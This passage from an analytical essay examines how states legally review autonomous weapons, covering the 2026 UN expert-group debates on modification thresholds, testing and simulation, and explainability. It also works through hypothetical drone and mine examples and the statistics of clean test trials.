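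One likely reason is that the states taking part are the careful ones. SIPRI surveyed countries that already had procedures, and the Sydney meeting brought together states that largely agreed on the value of reviews. Giacca said that many other states rely on information from manufacturers or on reviews conducted elsewhere. Such states have little to present at an expert meeting and may prefer not to disclose this. The ICRC's training workshops for states without procedures address this gap more directly than another exchange among experienced reviewers would.

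### What common standards could cover

States can exchange practice for years without agreeing on how to review a weapon. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) noted that there were no established international standards for reviews, only the ICRC's guidance and commentary.

The list of questions would be the easiest thing to standardise, because most published procedures already include roughly the same ones. Definitions are harder to standardise. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the Protocol does not define a "new" weapon, which matters for software that changes every few months. Belgium's reviewers treat any weapon not yet in the Belgian arsenal as new, even if other armies have used it for decades. They also review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function.

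The GGE came close to negotiating a common criterion on 2 September 2026, when it discussed which modifications should trigger a fresh review. The chair's draft referred to changes with a "substantial impact" on how a system finds and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the word so that minor changes would not automatically require a review. Britain preferred "material" because reviewers were more familiar with the term. The United States preferred to delete the provision, but offered an alternative test of whether the change could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change when an army may lawfully use it.

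Suppose the maker of the radar-hunting drone fits a battery that lasts twice as long. The software still recognises targets as before, but the reviewers may have approved the drone on the assumption that it could search for only an hour. Two ministries applying the same wording in good faith could disagree about whether the change requires a new review. To apply the standard consistently, they would have to share worked examples as well as the wording.

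Common requirements for evidence would probably help importers most. Under the ICRC's guide, a buyer should obtain all relevant data from the seller before signing a contract. If ten small armies asked for the same test records in the same format, a manufacturer could prepare them once and would find it harder to refuse. The buyers would not have to share the results with one another.

Governments might agree only on what they all do already, particularly in a forum that works by consensus. A ministry could then use the weak standard to defend a review that consisted only of completing the form. Voluntary tools avoid this problem, but states can ignore them. UNIDIR, for example, held four morning workshops on its combat scenarios during the GGE's final session. They were open to all delegates, including those from countries with no review procedure, which was an advantage over a meeting of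 established reviewers.

### One mine, two answers

Even a very detailed common method would not make all reviewers reach the same verdict. Consider the case of a hypothetical mine that detects the sounds of engines and footsteps, uses software designed to recognise enemy tanks and armed soldiers, and explodes when either comes close. The ICRC regards ordinary victim-activated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, so this mine would be a more sophisticated version of them.

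Suppose two reviewers receive the same technical file, for a mine with software meant to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and work through the same questions. One works for a party to the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention and can stop almost at once, at the question of whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon. The Convention prohibits mines designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person and to injure or kill. A soldier is a person, so the mine would be prohibited even if tests showed that the software never mistook a farmer for a soldier.

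The other reviewer's state is outside that Convention but has joined the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which restricts mines without banning all anti-personnel ones. This reviewer must go on to ask whether the mine causes unnecessary suffering and whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. If tests show that the software often mistakes a farmer with a hoe for a rifleman, the reviewer should reject the mine as indiscriminate. If the software performs well, the reviewer might approve the mine on condition that troops fence and monitor the minefield and that the mine disables itself after a set time.

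The same country can reach different answers about the same weapon when its treaty obligations change. Finland left the Mine Ban Convention in January 2026. A Finnish reviewer would have had to reject an anti-personnel mine in December 2025 but could have considered approving it a few weeks later on the same evidence.

A common method is more useful when the facts are in doubt. Suppose the designers intended the mine only for tanks, but a person pushing a loaded handcart sometimes sets it off. Parties to the Convention have long disagreed about whether it covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can trigger by accident. An agreed test could record how often the mine would have exploded as people walked, ran and pushed loads past the sensor. Both reviewers would then know how serious the problem was, although the parties would still have to settle what the Convention means by "designed".

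In August 2026, the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by people. States that accepted it would no longer reach different verdicts on the soldier-hunting mine, because the ban would change the law their reviewers apply, which a common standard for reviews cannot do.

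## Whether national reviews are enough: campaigners' objections and the limits of testing

The Stop Killer Robots coalition and one of its members, Article 36, want a treaty on autonomous weapons and do not accept national reviews as a substitute. They object partly to current practice. Perhaps twenty governments conduct reviews, the lawyers who assess a weapon usually work for the ministry that wants it, and outsiders rarely see their conclusions. Campaigners also object that reviewers can only apply existing law, which does not say how much control a person must keep over a weapon that picks its own targets.

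The objection about control is the hardest to answer. A commander might study the map and send the radar-hunting drone over ten square kilometres for half an hour, or might send it over a whole province for two days. The rules on distinction and precautions apply to both missions, but no treaty sets a maximum area or duration. One reviewer may allow an hour and another a day, and both may sincerely believe they have applied the law. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should limit the duration, area, target types and number of engagements, but the draft contained no figures.

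Governments also disagree about the principle. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) says the September report does affirm that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Türkiye stated for the record that it understands such references to create no new legal standard, so reviewers still have no shared way to apply the agreed phrase.

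### What the campaigners asked for

Early in 2025, the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its potential effects where they meant to use it. The group wanted the section on reviews and testing rewritten so that any development process would produce weapons users could understand well enough.

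The chair later added language on understanding and then softened it. On 3 September 2026 he explained that states would find it difficult to ensure understanding, so the revised draft required only that a weapon's capabilities and effects "can be understood". This weakened the protection campaigners had gained, because a weapon can be understandable in principle even if its crew does not understand how it works. A reviewer may still find the softer version easier to apply, since lawyers usually finish their review before the army has trained a crew.

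Stop Killer Robots addressed the review paragraph in *Box IV* (4 March 2026), arguing that the whole section, including the parts on testing and training, should become binding law. It asked the Group to delete "significant" from the clause on modified weapons, because a state could use the word to avoid a new review. It also warned that simulations reveal little about the more complex systems.

### Can reviews and new rules coexist?

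The usual reply to campaigners is that states can have both national reviews and a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots would keep reviews and have the treaty require them. Russia argues that reviews make further prohibitions unnecessary, but the CCW's history is evidence against this. The ICRC reminded delegates on 2 September that Article 3 of Amended Protocol II restates general rules for mines and booby traps, while Articles 4 to 7 add specific restrictions. States that joined the protocol continued to review mines and had more precise rules to apply.

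A treaty on autonomous weapons could help reviewers in the same way. If it limited the drone to an hour's search, the lawyers could check for a timer instead of debating what the principle of precautions implies. The treaty would also depend on reviews, because somebody in each ministry has to notice when a weapon breaks the limit. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. The November talks produced no binding rules, Foulkes (2026) reported for NPR in *Killer robots*, so for now reviewers have to work without a treaty.

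Sharing practice would help most with the problem that few states conduct reviews, since a ministry with no procedure could borrow one. It would do little about the problem of states judging their own weapons. A government might be embarrassed to admit at an expert meeting that its procurement office can overrule its lawyers, but still allow it. Outsiders could check the lawyers' reasoning only if states disclosed their findings, which defenders of confidentiality say would harm security. Neither sharing practice nor disclosing findings would settle how much human control a reviewer should require. Even with the entire file, an outsider would know only as much about a weapon's behavior as the tests had shown.

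### The same drone in two places

The effects of an autonomous weapon depend far more on its surroundings than a rifle's do, because they vary with what its sensors happen to detect. A rifle works in much the same way in a city as in a forest, and the person holding it decides what to shoot.

Suppose the radar-hunting drone always recognises a military radar, and mistakes a civilian radar for a military one 1% of the time. An army sends enough drones to attack everything they identify as military. Along a front line with equal numbers of military and civilian radars, the drones would hit about one civilian radar for every hundred military ones. On a coast with a hundred civilian radars for each military one, they would hit about as many civilian radars as military ones. The error rate is the same in both places, so a reviewer who receives only that figure cannot tell whether the drone is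 acceptable.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this belongs in a review. The Pentagon's manual leaves most of it to the people who use the weapon. Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, argues in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) that when software takes over a task the law regulates, the reviewer has to assess how the software performs it. This seems right for the drone, because nobody will be looking at the radar when its software triggers the dive. Two states that disagree on this could fill in the same checklist yet ask their engineers for quite different evidence.

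That evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Engineers test a system to collect data on what it does, and evaluate the data to judge how well the system performs. They verify that it meets its written specification and validate that it does what its users need. The drone could recognise every radar listed in its specification and still fail validation if the enemy has bought a different model. Few lawyers can repeat this work, so the quality of a review depends heavily on whether they know what to ask the engineers for.

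### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the engineers report 300 independent trials in which the drone met a civilian radar and never attacked it. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians would say that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

For *n* clean trials, the upper limit *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and they would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

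The result holds only for the version of the drone that the engineers tested and the conditions they tested it in. If they ran 290 of the trials in open desert and ten near an airport, all without a failure, the airport trials would be compatible with a failure rate there of up to 26%. The trials also have to be independent, because replaying one recorded radar signal 300 times reveals little more than playing it once.

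Even careful testers can overestimate how well a result will carry over to new cases. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues built a new test set for image-recognition software, following the original collection method as closely as they could. The software's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures. The study concerned photographs, not weapons, and nobody was trying to fool the software, whereas an enemy will try to fool the drone and will look for conditions in which it fails.

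A common standard that required only "adequate testing" would not make two ministries' results comparable. States would have to define a failure, since a drone that does not attack its target and one that dives on an airport have failed in very different ways. They would have to decide whether to count failures per radar encountered, per flight or per hour. They would also have to list the conditions that require separate results, set a minimum number of trials or a confidence level for each, and prohibit testing on data that the developer had used for training. The test record would have to identify the exact software version and sensors.

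States could agree on all of that without agreeing on an acceptable failure rate, which humanitarian law does not supply.

### Simulations and the people who run them

Running 300 trials in each of ten sets of conditions would take 3,000 flights, which few armies would pay for. Much of the evidence will therefore come from simulation, so the wording of the GGE's testing clause matters to reviewers. The December draft encouraged "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. By September the chair had dropped "realistic", partly because delegations could not agree on what it meant.

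Australia and Mexico asked for the word to be restored, and Ireland argued that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The ICRC offered a compromise that several delegations liked, under which simulations would be, as far as feasible, "representative" of the expected environment. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since a state might establish performance by other means. Utrecht University's delegation made the most useful point for reviewers. According to the United Nations transcript, it objected that the chair had also removed "variable" before "environments", which would allow a state to test in a narrow range of settings, such as the desert used for the engineers' 290 trials, even if it meant to fight in different ones.

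Russia proposed testing "within simulations in the operational environment". Brazil would have preferred to keep the word "realistic", and it cautioned against any wording that might suggest states could test these weapons in real operations. Combat would provide realistic data, but the legal review should take place before a weapon is used in combat.

Stop Killer Robots raised a more basic doubt in March, when it told the Group that realistic simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" systems will behave, meaning those that always respond to the same input in the same way. Determinism is the wrong distinction, because the calculation for 300 trials works just as well for a system with some randomness, and a large neural network can be fully deterministic and still behave in ways its makers don't understand. The coalition has a stronger point about complexity. The more features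 of its surroundings a system responds to, the smaller the share of possible situations that any simulation can cover, and programmers can include only the sources of confusion they have thought of.

Reviewers also benefit from testers who have no stake in the purchase. In the United States, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the armed services' tests and report on them independently. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying that some of its work was redundant. The cut leaves fewer independent experts to question a test plan before a lawyer relies on the results, though the services still test their own weapons and the cut does not prove that American legal reviews have become worse. A foreign government could not have learned of the cut from the Pentagon's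 published directive on autonomous weapons, so states that share their practice should probably include how many independent testers they employ.

### Predictability and explainability

The GGE also argued over whether a weapon should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four terms on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that a commander cannot judge an attack in advance unless the system behaves predictably and consistently, and that investigators cannot establish afterwards who was responsible unless they can trace and explain what the system did.

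Explanations would help a reviewer before any attack. If the engineers can show that the drone mistakes one model of airport radar for a military one because the two send similar pulses, the lawyers can forbid its use near that model. If nobody knows the cause, the lawyers have to either impose a very wide exclusion zone or refuse to approve the drone.

Russia objected that the concepts were unclear, India had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", and China wanted to delete every term except "reliable". Türkiye considered absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems. France supported the terms but suggested "adequately predictable", since full explainability may be impossible or unnecessary. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report omits all four terms.

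A reviewer can still demand most of the same evidence. Utrecht's delegation pointed out that an attacker must already be able to foresee an attack's effects to meet the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality. Losing traceability matters more, because other parts of the text hardly covered it. Utrecht had proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a system functioned. Reviewers could have used those logs to check whether the drone behaved in the field as it had in the tests.

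### Weapons that change after the review

Developers update AI systems continuously, as observers pointed out at the chair's consultation in January 2026. Acheson reported that they wanted the text to specify new training and technical support whenever a state modified a weapon. Updates often help by repairing faults and countering new forms of jamming. But the 300 clean trials tested only the old version, and an update that improves software on average can make it worse at particular tasks. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong, Kundu and colleagues, 2021) found that more accurate new image classifiers still misclassified some pictures that their predecessors had got right. An update might halve the drone's errors overall but cause it to misidentify one kind of harbour radar that the old version had always identified correctly.

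A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder still to review, because each unit may behave differently and there is no fixed version to test. A reviewer could approve it on condition that the army switches learning off during missions, retrains the software at base and tests the result before release. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already sets a similar requirement, under which a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning.

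The GGE's clause on modifications would have dealt with the legal side. Russia wanted to delete it because, it argued, the idea of a legal review already covers modified weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. Chile agreed that Article 36 already requires a fresh review whenever a modification alters how a weapon functions, but it called the clause non-negotiable. Switzerland replied that the paragraph's first part did not explicitly cover modifications, and Pakistan thought the clause mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. If Russia is right about the law, the clause would have added little to its obligations, although other states can invoke a written threshold more easily than an implied one.

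The American alternative was a legal test rather than a technical one, based on whether a change could affect when an army may lawfully use the weapon. Brazil and Norway showed interest. The test's advantage is that it excludes software changes with no legal consequence but could still cover the longer-lasting battery. It works only if the first review recorded the circumstances in which the army could lawfully use the weapon, because a record of approval alone gives the next reviewer nothing to compare.

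Most other delegations argued about the threshold. New Zealand doubted that a state could recognise a "substantial" impact without a review. It suggested covering modifications that "may affect" a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects, or using the word "material", which Britain also preferred. Belgium, Ireland and Mozambique were open to a change. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair announced on 3 September that the revised text used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

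The term "material" may be more familiar, but New Zealand's objection applies equally to it, because nobody can tell from a list of code changes whether the drone will now confuse a harbour radar with a military one. "May affect" comes closer to solving the problem, but it risks requiring lawyers to review every minor patch.

States could avoid this problem by separating the technical check from the legal one. Engineers would rerun a fixed set of tests after every change, and lawyers would reopen the review if the results changed by more than an agreed margin. These tests would need more trials than those for the original approval, because an update that raised the drone's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would have more than one chance in five of passing 300 trials without a failure.
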